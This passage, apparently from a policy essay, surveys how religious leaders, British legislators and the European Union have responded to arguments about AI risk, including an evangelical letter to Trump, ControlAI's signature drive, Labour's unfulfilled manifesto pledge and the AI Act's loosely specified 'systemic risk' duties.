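Religious leaders have mainly spoken of human dignity. Pope Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because AI threatens workers as factories did in the time of Leo XIII. In May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two American evangelical leaders allied with Trump, sent him a letter urging him to develop useful AI tools quickly but not machines that are smarter than people and beyond anyone's control. Their argument is close to the secular case for restraint, but Trump's opposition to a slowdown suggests that the letter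 had little effect on him.

British legislators have been unusually open to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI collected 125 of their signatures on a statement, but signing a statement places no burden on anyone. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and by the end of 2025 its government had still not introduced a bill.

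European legislators accepted the argument about danger more fully than Congress has, but they also made concessions for fear of falling behind. The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The final act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks" but, as Just Security points out, doesn't specify by how much, which leaves much of the judgement to the companies.
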